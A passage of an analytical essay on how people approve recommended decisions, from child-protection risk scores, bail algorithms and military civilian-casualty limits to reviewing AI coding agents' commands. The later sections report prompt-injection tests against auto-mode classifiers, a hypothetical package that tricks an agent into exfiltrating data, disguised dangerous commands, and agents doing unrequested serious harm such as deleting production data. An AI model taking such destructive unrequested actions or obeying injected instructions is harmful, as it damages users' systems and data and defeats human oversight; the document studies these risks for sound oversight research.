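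Child protection screeners evidently had some way of identifying dangerous reports other than the displayed risk score. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and in around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15 percent of the others.

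Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They treated overestimated cases differently from correctly scored ones only at the top of the scale, where they were less likely to send an investigator for the overestimated cases. They investigated 66 percent of the cases that showed the flag requiring a supervisor's approval, but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

That fall doesn't prove that a false flag was harmless, because the relevant comparison is with similar cases that had no flag. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) made that comparison in a longer study with the same main title, using 10,946 calls from after the tool's introduction and controlling for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. Cases with a false flag were more likely to be investigated than comparable cases without a flag, and investigators were less likely to find that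 the family needed services. Automation bias would produce both differences, but only 41 cases had a false flag, and the first difference was not statistically significant by the study's standard. Wrongly missing flags made no visible difference, as screeners investigated children at the highest calculated risk about equally often with or without the flag.

The fault did not affect cases at random, which limits what the study can establish. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a case's other features whether its score would be wrong. Among cases with the same correct score, those that had been underestimated were also more likely to end in services than those scored correctly, so they were probably more dangerous than even the correct score would have suggested. A low score might have made a screener less concerned about an alarming call, but the screener might still have sent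 an investigator. The study shows that screeners used other information, but it cannot show how many more children they would have reached with the correct scores.

The screeners' circumstances were also favourable. The true records remained in the county's data system, so a screener who looked up the family would find the history the tool had missed. Many screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived and knew how to read those records. Most errors were also small. Among cases that should have carried the flag, only 10 percent had a score off by more than 5 points. The engineer with the deletion request would be in a similar position if the tool had failed to read the refunds table but the engineer could still query it, and had done so often enough to think of doing it again.

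In Maryland, people made mistakes in calculating the sentences that guidelines recommended, and those mistakes affected judges' decisions. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway and others, which found that judges became more lenient with violent offenders when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. A court that checked only whether its judges ever rejected an error would have missed the effect of the low recommendations.

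### Whether overrides improve on the score

Allegheny's screeners were right to distrust a broken tool, but deciding when to override a working one is a harder test of people's judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode its risk algorithm, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

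A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more of them miss court or be arrested again, but that alone doesn't mean the judge predicts poorly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened had the court released the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges. This is reasonable because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

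At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 24 more cases of misconduct per 1,000 people released than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in politics, years of experience and how often they overrode the algorithm, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

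These results depend on estimated outcomes and on the assumption that judges should care only about missed court dates and new arrests. The law in this city restricts bail judges to those concerns. Angelova and colleagues also tried several ways of estimating the outcomes and several definitions of misconduct, and got similar results. The assumption would be wrong for Virginia's sentencing judges, who may properly consider blame.

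The two findings are compatible because the screeners and the judges faced different tests. The Allegheny errors contradicted records that a screener could open, and the tool did not use the content of the call. A bail judge's extra information is often a defendant's manner or an out-of-state address, which the weaker judges treated as more revealing than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues never compared the screeners with a correctly working tool at the same rate of investigation, so nobody knows whether the screeners' ordinary overrides would have passed the test that most judges failed.

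Overrides can be unequal as well as inaccurate. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), which both Allegheny papers summarise, found that Kentucky judges overrode the tool's low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more. The detention gap between Black and white defendants grew after the tool was introduced, even though everyone was scored with the same formula.

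In Allegheny, Fogliato and colleagues found no such pattern. After the tool arrived, screeners investigated 62 percent of cases involving Black children and 53 percent of other cases, the same 9-point gap as before. If the county had instead automatically investigated the cases with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent, a 15-point gap. People narrowed the gap in Allegheny but widened it in Kentucky, so human review does not consistently make the use of scores fairer or less fair.

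### Better decisions without higher compliance

The strongest evidence that a risk score can help comes from Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores shown to or hidden from the team. When a score was available, the teams wrote it down in at least 73 percent of cases.

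Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just met that standard (*p* = 0.046). When investigators visited a family, they found an injured child in about 11 percent of cases where the team had the score and 6 percent where it did not.

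The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about the same share of families as before, and children with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than children with low ones, whether or not the team could see the score. But the teams chose different families for reasons outside the score. Their notes contain more words about custody, siblings, and what was new in a family with a long history. Almost all of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's past and left them more attention for the present allegation. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding people to think about history.

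A good reason not to send investigators strictly in order of risk is that a risk score forecasts what will happen without an intervention, while the team needs to know what a visit would change. Of the children with the highest score, 30 percent had already had an investigation within the past year, and another might have added little. Imai and colleagues make the same point about bail by sorting defendants into four types. Some would reoffend whatever the judge decided, some would not reoffend either way, some would reoffend only if the judge did not set bail, and some would reoffend only if the judge set it. A forecast of reoffending on release gives the same high number to a person whom bail would stop and a person whom it wouldn't.

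Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule requiring teams to investigate every child above a cut-off score would probably have done worse than the teams did with the score as advice. This comparison is less certain than the trial's results, because the algorithm didn't make the decisions for any group of families in the trial.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*) ran a similar trial in Northampton County with 4,752 reports over 14 months. Supervisors there did act on high scores. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, with little change for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. So the score seems to have helped in both trials, by drawing attention to other facts in the first and more directly in the second.

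Both trials lasted less than a year and a half, and the fading in Kentucky took longer than that to become clear. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) followed a western county for almost two years after it introduced a score. For technical reasons, only teams that met in the morning, not the afternoon, could see it. Teams that saw the score investigated fewer low-risk families and chose a gentler kind of assessment for some others. The effects were small, did not extend to high-risk cases and weakened over time. The county's earlier records don't distinguish morning from afternoon meetings, so the researchers couldn't check how similar the two had been before the score. But Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she had no obvious reason to look for a weak effect.

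### Who gets the blame

A judge may read in the newspaper about a violent crime committed by someone they released, but will probably never find out that someone they detained was harmless. When approvers have more to fear from one mistake than from the other, a recommendation is useful to them whether or not it is accurate, because they can cite it afterwards to defend their decision.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information in a risk score. Until June 2011, Kentucky judges saw a defendant's risk score without a recommendation. After that, they also saw a recommendation for lenient bail, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. The predictions stayed the same. For defendants close to the cut-off, the recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common.

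The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants' risk, so better information can't explain the change. Albright attributes it to the recommendation reducing the blame a judge would carry for a mistake. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Busy judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state considers normal, and some may have followed it to save effort.

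Elections offer another test because they change how politically exposed a judge is but not the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a competitive partisan election, the judges facing it became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon after the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

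Fear of blame explains the election result better than saved effort does, because the effort saved by following a score would not change as an election approached. A high rate of agreement with a score is therefore poor evidence that approvers trust it. In Kentucky, a recommendation gave judges cover to be lenient, and before an election a different recommendation gave judges cover, or pressure, to be strict. Both effects could occur without judges changing their minds about how dangerous a defendant was.

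Allegheny's flag more openly made it harder to close a high-scoring case, because a screener who wanted to do so had to ask a supervisor first. The extra step pushed decisions toward investigation, as the county wanted. Before the tool existed, screeners investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. Even so, in about a third of the cases that displayed the flag, a screener and a supervisor agreed not to investigate.

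## How casualty limits were used to approve strikes

The casualty cut-off for air strikes officially determines only who must approve a strike. But the approving officer can also treat an estimate below the cut-off as a reason to go ahead, and later cite it if asked why civilians died. Kentucky judges could similarly point to a recommendation if a defendant they released did harm.

### A number to settle the lawyers

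Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel who ran the Predator operations cell, traces the cut-off to October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten told Defense Daily that the general in charge wanted to fire, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped him because four people were standing near Omar and nobody could prove they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the drone lost him.

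Several months later, by Gersten's account, US Central Command held a conference to agree on civilian casualty cut-offs in advance. If the cut-off was six and the crew counted four civilians, the general could fire, and he could use a "definitive, objective, quantifiable number" to overrule the lawyers. Before drones, few people outside the chain of command could watch a strike develop. Live video let more people watch, and they wanted a say. The cut-off was meant to end the discussion. Gersten's account of the motive needs some caution because he is only one witness and he disliked both the lawyers' role and the number.

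The values are classified, and what is public comes from leaked documents and interviews. McNeal reports that in Iraq around 2005, a pre-planned strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, one expected casualty was enough. Military Times and BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* add other values:

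| War and period | Reported cut-off | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, around 2005 | 30 | McNeal |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, around 2010 | 1 | McNeal |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, March 2015 | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, early 2016 | 0 to 10 or more, depending on target and place | Military Times |

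The two figures for Afghanistan may refer to different targets or different levels of command. McNeal mentions reports that the Secretary later delegated the decision to Central Command.

Six anonymous defence officials described the 2016 sliding scale for civilian casualties to Military Times. Since autumn 2015, the general running the war against ISIS had been able to approve strikes that previously needed Central Command's permission, because asking took time and some targets disappeared. In several areas he could accept up to 10 civilian casualties. An area could be a single city block, and the permission could last a few hours. The officials said the limit rose with the value of the target, and the riskiest strikes still went to the White House. When BuzzFeed News asked about the limit, the Pentagon said its practices "incorporate all feasible measures" to reduce civilian casualties.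 The White House would not discuss specifics.

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine. "We did not find them to be either effective or useful," a spokesman told Defense Daily. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, also saw little use in it, because nobody had verified the estimates it depended on. But Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, thought the military needed a firm check all the more if it could not measure how many civilians it was killing.

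### Israel's limit of 20

Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers the authority to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. This meant it could bomb rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until they were alone outside. It also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. These findings come from Kingsley's December 2024 investigation for the New York Times. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to choose or vet targets, according to a Reuters summary in The Nightly, *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*.

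The military acknowledged its rules had changed after October 7 and said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. From November 2023 it tightened the rules, halving the number of civilians officers could put at risk to hit a low-level target, but the rules remained far looser than before the war.

The Israeli order's cut-off of 20 was lower than the 30 that applied in Iraq, but it covered ordinary fighters. Gersten recalls that US forces kept values like 30 for someone as important as Osama bin Laden, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. The Israeli campaign also had far more strikes, and its estimates often came from phone data. With no daily limit, a hundred approved strikes with estimates of 20 each can put 2,000 people at risk.

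Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. That is consistent with the looser rules, though Gaza's population density and the pace of the bombing would also have raised the count.

### What would show laundering

Under Rubel and colleagues' test, a general who picks a cut-off of 20 and openly defends that choice has only delegated some approvals. If he says only that a strike "was within limits", he is laundering, because no one is explaining why that limit was chosen.

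Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a human operator is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system involved. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

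One sign of laundering would be a limit that changes while the action stays the same, as Israel's did. An officer who could not order a strike on a militant's home on October 6 could order it a few days later, with the same family inside. This isn't proof of laundering, because the law weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and commanders could honestly believe that killing a fighter mattered more once the war had begun. But an honest change of this kind comes with a reason that others can examine. The public learned of the new limit from journalists, and the military's reply to the Times defended its conduct in general terms without explaining why the limit was 20.

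US limits also changed, sometimes within minutes. During 2015 and 2016, Gersten was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the war against ISIS. When a strike would exceed the cut-off, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, and ask for a value of 15. "100 times out of 100," he told Defense Daily, Austin told him to do what he thought best. Because Gersten had asked for approval and Austin had left the judgement to him, each man could have said that the other had decided. Gersten instead takes responsibility, describing the decisions as his own judgement of proportionality. Austin's perfect record of approval doesn't show that he would have agreed to whatever Gersten proposed, since Gersten may have woken him only about strikes he was sure of.

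Another sign would be planners reworking an estimate until it passes. The planners at Hawija adjusted the weapon until their model estimated zero deaths, but McNeal points out that a smaller bomb, or one set off in the far corner of a room, can spare the people next door. To tell whether planners reduced the danger or just changed the assumptions, an investigator would need the discarded versions of the estimate, which militaries don't publish.

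Changing the description of a target can also get a strike approved. Before strikes in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, officials removed a building from a restricted list because they judged that only ISIS used it. Khan found a warning in the intelligence file that the evidence for this was "insufficient". The strikes killed at least 10 civilians.

In November 2016 a task force bombed what it took to be an ISIS explosives factory north of Raqqa. A military review found that the site was more likely a cotton gin. The task force still defended the strike, instead citing a news report that ISIS controlled three-quarters of the country's cotton. This is as close as the published cases come to a justification found afterwards, although no casualty cut-off was involved.

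The third sign would be someone justifying a strike solely by saying that it was "below the limit". A US intelligence official once asked a team in the special operations drone programme how it decided that too many civilians were present. A soldier answered, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." BuzzFeed News reported the remark, citing a source who was in the room. It is a single second-hand quotation, and the soldier may have been describing his authority rather than his reasons for striking. A former senior military lawyer told the same outlet that the number was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack" and did not settle whether to attack.

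The rules support the lawyer, since officials told Khan that an expected toll counted as proportional only if it was within the cut-off and the approving officer reasonably believed it was proportional. An estimate of 4 against a cut-off of 10 therefore doesn't settle the main question of whether the target is worth four lives. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer who now teaches law, told BuzzFeed News that no table equates a tank with two civilian casualties or a command post with five. The cut-off is the only number available for comparison, so it is easy to see why a soldier would use it as the answer. Gersten's account of the conference suggests that some of the cut-off's designers wanted commanders to use it that way, at least in arguments with lawyers.

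Elish's crumple zone fits the strikes on ISIS poorly, because hardly anyone took the blame. None of the 1,311 military assessments that Khan obtained contains a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, though one mentions a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. The command that had approved a strike often examined it too. The military's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a cause for discipline under the law of armed conflict. That principle is fair for any one strike, but if it is applied to every case in the archive, nobody is answerable for the pattern of mistakes.

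### Precision, procedure and Talon Anvil

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who had asked for the estimates to be tested, told Khan that precise weapons and elaborate procedures may have an unspoken purpose, which she paraphrased as creating "greater legal and moral space for greater risk". Lewis said the military uses its new weapons to make attacks it could not have made before, not to "buy down risk for civilians".

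Suppose the cut-off is 10 casualties and an old bomb would cause an estimated 25 on a city street, so it is not dropped. A new missile lowers the estimate to 5, and a commander approves the strike. The strike looks humane compared with the bombing, which would have caused five times as many casualties. But the bombing would not have happened, so the missile raises expected casualties on that street from 0 to 5. Whether the strike is wrong depends on what it achieves.

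Lewis's point assumes that people follow the procedure. Khan also describes Talon Anvil, a top-secret US strike cell that carried out a significant part of the air war against ISIS in Syria. People who worked with it said it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. In 2019 it ordered a bombing that killed dozens of civilians, which the military hid from public view. The Pentagon later ordered a new high-level investigation of that strike. Sidestepping a procedure is a different fault from laundering, because the people doing it don't rely on the procedure's result. But the two can support each other, because officials who defend an air campaign by describing its rigorous approval process are also defending strikes by a unit that reportedly avoided much of that process.

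### What a limit can prevent

The argument for casualty cut-offs is that without one, an approver can approve anything that seems worthwhile at the time. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calls the cut-off a "forcing mechanism" because setting it makes commanders discuss, before a campaign begins, how much civilian harm they will accept. The cut-off also gives planners a reason to look for a safer plan, since they don't need to call headquarters about a plan that falls below it. The officials who spoke to Military Times described safer plans such as striking a bank at night and dropping leaflets so that the drivers of oil tankers could flee before the bombs fell.

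Casualty limits prevented some strikes. Soon after the bombing of Syria began in 2014, commanders had located seven buildings in Raqqa that ISIS used as headquarters. A retired officer involved in targeting said all seven were lawful targets, but commanders did not strike them because civilians lived too close.

A limit only makes planners consider the options they have. In Mosul in 2016, the approving official saved more precise weapons for other strikes, and a bomb aimed at one car hit three and killed three civilians. Strict limits also have drawbacks. David Deptula, a retired general, argues that the zero cut-off gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. A former official told BuzzFeed News that militants who know the rule will never travel without "a woman in the front seat and a child in the back", which would endanger some of the people the rule was meant to protect.

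Woods says there is "strong evidence" that a lower casualty limit means fewer civilian deaths, but he gave Defense Daily no figures. Comparing campaigns wouldn't settle whether he is right, because a military tends to set low limits in wars where it has less reason to bomb crowded places. A better test would be a single campaign in which the limit changed and little else did.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan under a stricter standard

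In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) studied a change in the standard for US drone strikes outside declared war zones. Under President Obama, the required confidence that no civilian would die rose from "reasonable certainty" to "near certainty". Obama announced the change in May 2013, but officials told the researchers that the new standard had come into use about two years earlier.

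The study uses the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes in Pakistan, which give a minimum and a maximum number of civilian deaths for each strike. The researchers added up the midpoints by month. They then used a *regression discontinuity in time*, which fits one line to the months before the policy change and another to the months after, and measures the gap between them at the date of the change. If deaths had been falling steadily anyway, the lines would meet. A sudden drop at that date suggests that the policy caused it, provided nothing else changed then.

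With July 2011 as the cutoff, civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month, or 2 per strike. The plain averages show a similar drop, from 11.9 deaths a month before to 1.7 after. The researchers found no sudden change in the number of strikes or militant deaths. They estimate that the standard prevented 320 civilian deaths in all.

The study's main weakness is how it dates the standard. Nobody recorded when the standard took effect, so the researchers estimated the date from their interviews and a statistical search for the sharpest change in casualties. They then measured the fall in deaths at a date they had chosen partly because deaths fell there. This is good evidence of a drop in 2011, but much weaker evidence of what caused it. By then, as the researchers acknowledge, US forces had killed the most dangerous militants in Pakistan, and those who remained may have changed their habits. The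 researchers had wanted to compare Pakistan with a country where the standard did not change, but the only candidate, Afghanistan, lacked suitable data.

The result is also statistically fragile. The estimate of 12 comes from the 22 months on either side of the date, and its *p*-value is 0.069 with the more cautious of the paper's two bias corrections, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With four years on either side, the estimate falls to about 8.5 deaths a month, with a *p*-value of 0.144. The researchers found no significant jump when they looked at single strikes instead of monthly totals, though one would be expected there because the policy works by making officials examine each strike more closely. The paper also gives two different totals for its strikes, 351 in the text and 430 in a table.

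The effect of the casualty limit is also hard to isolate because the policy had other requirements. It demanded near certainty about the target's identity, a continuing threat to Americans and no feasible way to capture the person. Earlier strikes had sometimes relied on behaviour that merely looked like a terrorist's. If misidentification had caused most of the civilian deaths, the identity rule could have prevented them without the casualty rule. The study therefore gives moderate support to the idea that a stricter approval standard saves lives, but it doesn't show how much a limit on expected deaths would do by itself.

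Raman and colleagues also mention that when US forces in Afghanistan rewarded soldiers for "courageous restraint", more civilians survived but more American troops died, and the scheme did not last.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

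The best-supported part of the story is that the US military relied on outdated intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) report this in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, citing people familiar with the matter. Other news organisations have reported the same, though they may have spoken to some of the same officials. The school had once been part of the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Satellite images described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged them in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times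 after that but never updated its entry.

Accounts differ more about the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software the military uses to plan strikes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven let staff do in minutes what had taken hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag stale intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. If this account is right, their reliance on the software was a clear case of automation bias.

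*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over decades. The two accounts are compatible, since one group can make an error and another can trust software to catch it. Albergotti describes Anthropic's Claude as a component of Maven that scans and summarises documents. The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither reports that it picked the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had done so, Air Force Times reports.

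Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike. Albergotti's sources say people would normally review a target again in the last day or two before a strike, but that doesn't establish that anyone did so here. It is also unclear whether anyone did the optional vetting of the intelligence behind the target. According to Bloomberg, no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site, and Central Command's team of ten such specialists had shrunk to one.

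It is unclear from these accounts whether anyone calculated a collateral damage estimate for the strike, or what the approver saw. If planners calculated one while believing the school was a military building, the standard method would have counted civilians nearby but not the children inside. The strike might then have been approved even under a casualty limit of zero.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude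 was used...* (2026). Both answers suggest that responsibility lies with people in the military. If the eventual finding is that only the last reviewer was at fault, and that reviewer may have had just minutes and an old photograph to work with, Elish's term will fit Minab much better than it fits the strikes on ISIS.

The Pentagon has released very little. Airwars notes that by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Guard base. President Trump said that month that he did not think US forces were responsible. In July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was continuing, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In September a United Nations mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike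 was a war crime, but the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly finished for months and would not be released until after the November 3 elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says the findings were still unreleased on November 26.

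## How people approve AI agents' actions in practice

In August 2026 Anthropic published data on how people decide whether to let its coding agent run a command, a much smaller decision than a commander's.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though they may do so because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger. Even a good plan offers limited protection, because the agent can depart from it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

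Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5 percent allow every shell command, and another 43 percent allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 97 percent therefore covers only the requests that still reach someone. Users can still oversee an agent without approving each action, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

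*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let commands run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as "python3 setup.py", but not its effect on the files (a few reports involved both).

### One dangerous command

To test how well people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the auto mode classifier, an automated check that can replace the prompts, on the same commands.

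The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic adds that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

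If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. That would raise the catch rate from 89.0 percent with the classifier alone to 89.6 percent.

The testers caught few commands overall, and an even smaller share of those the classifier missed. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they refused 6. Some commands seem to be hard for both to catch. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so the 116 misses could be a handful of commands repeated many times.

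The figure of 943 also assumes that the person and the classifier can each block a command. If the classifier only flagged commands for a person to decide on, and people approved them as readily as the testers did, this arrangement would stop only the 137 that both caught. A warning would presumably make people more careful, but the study didn't test one.

### Fatigue and preparation

Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the later figure may come from less careful testers. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* named time and fatigue among the things that affect how closely they watch an agent. But fatigue can't be the main problem in Anthropic's study, since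 testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

How much a person adds to the classifier depends on the share of its misses they catch, and the testers caught 6 of 116. A reviewer who caught half would raise the total caught from 937 to 995, or 94.5 percent. Anthropic didn't test careful review, so this is only an illustration, but that catch rate is conceivable for a rare request that someone has prepared for. The engineer with the deletion request can open the accounts and ask the finance department about refunds to learn things the classifier can't see. The testers had one line of text among many similar ones, in code that wasn't theirs, so their results, though good evidence about routine prompts, are weak evidence about a review like the engineer's.

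### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions, Claude did harm rated 7 or higher (the level of deleting production data) that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

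These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 sessions in each mode do serious harm, and the pipeline flags all of them. If it also flags 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates will be 6.3 percent for manual mode and 2.4 percent for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally dangerous.

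Users also chose their own mode. People may prefer to approve each step when the work is riskier, such as changing a production system, which would make manual sessions look worse. Anthropic used a model as the grader, gave no session counts for calculating a margin of error, and was studying a product it was about to make the default. These problems make the comparison between the two modes weak. The 6.3 percent itself is harder to dismiss, because in those sessions manual approval had not prevented serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for.

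Two outside firms tested auto mode by attacking it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared attacks that had worked, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03 percent of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with the automated reviewer.

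Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a command that secretly sends out the user's data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent that.

### The browser game

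People are easy to fool in the same way, judging by a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed a third of the threats, and the misses depended on how alarming the command looked:

| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
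|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the task | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often failed to catch "npm run analyze", which 64.7 percent approved. The command runs whatever script a project file stores under the name "analyze". The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

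Players also blocked many safe commands, which Anthropic's study of testers doesn't measure. They blocked "rm -rf dist/", which only clears the output of an earlier build, 45 percent of the time. Although 35.2 percent of players caught every threat, only 20.8 percent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

The author warns that this was a short game under artificial time pressure, and that about 34 percent of the commands were threats. Players were looking for danger, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. That may largely explain why players caught two-thirds of the threats and testers fewer than one in seven, but the people and the commands also differed. The game is more useful for comparing commands than for estimating how often a developer at work would miss a threat.

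### Telling approvers what the action will do

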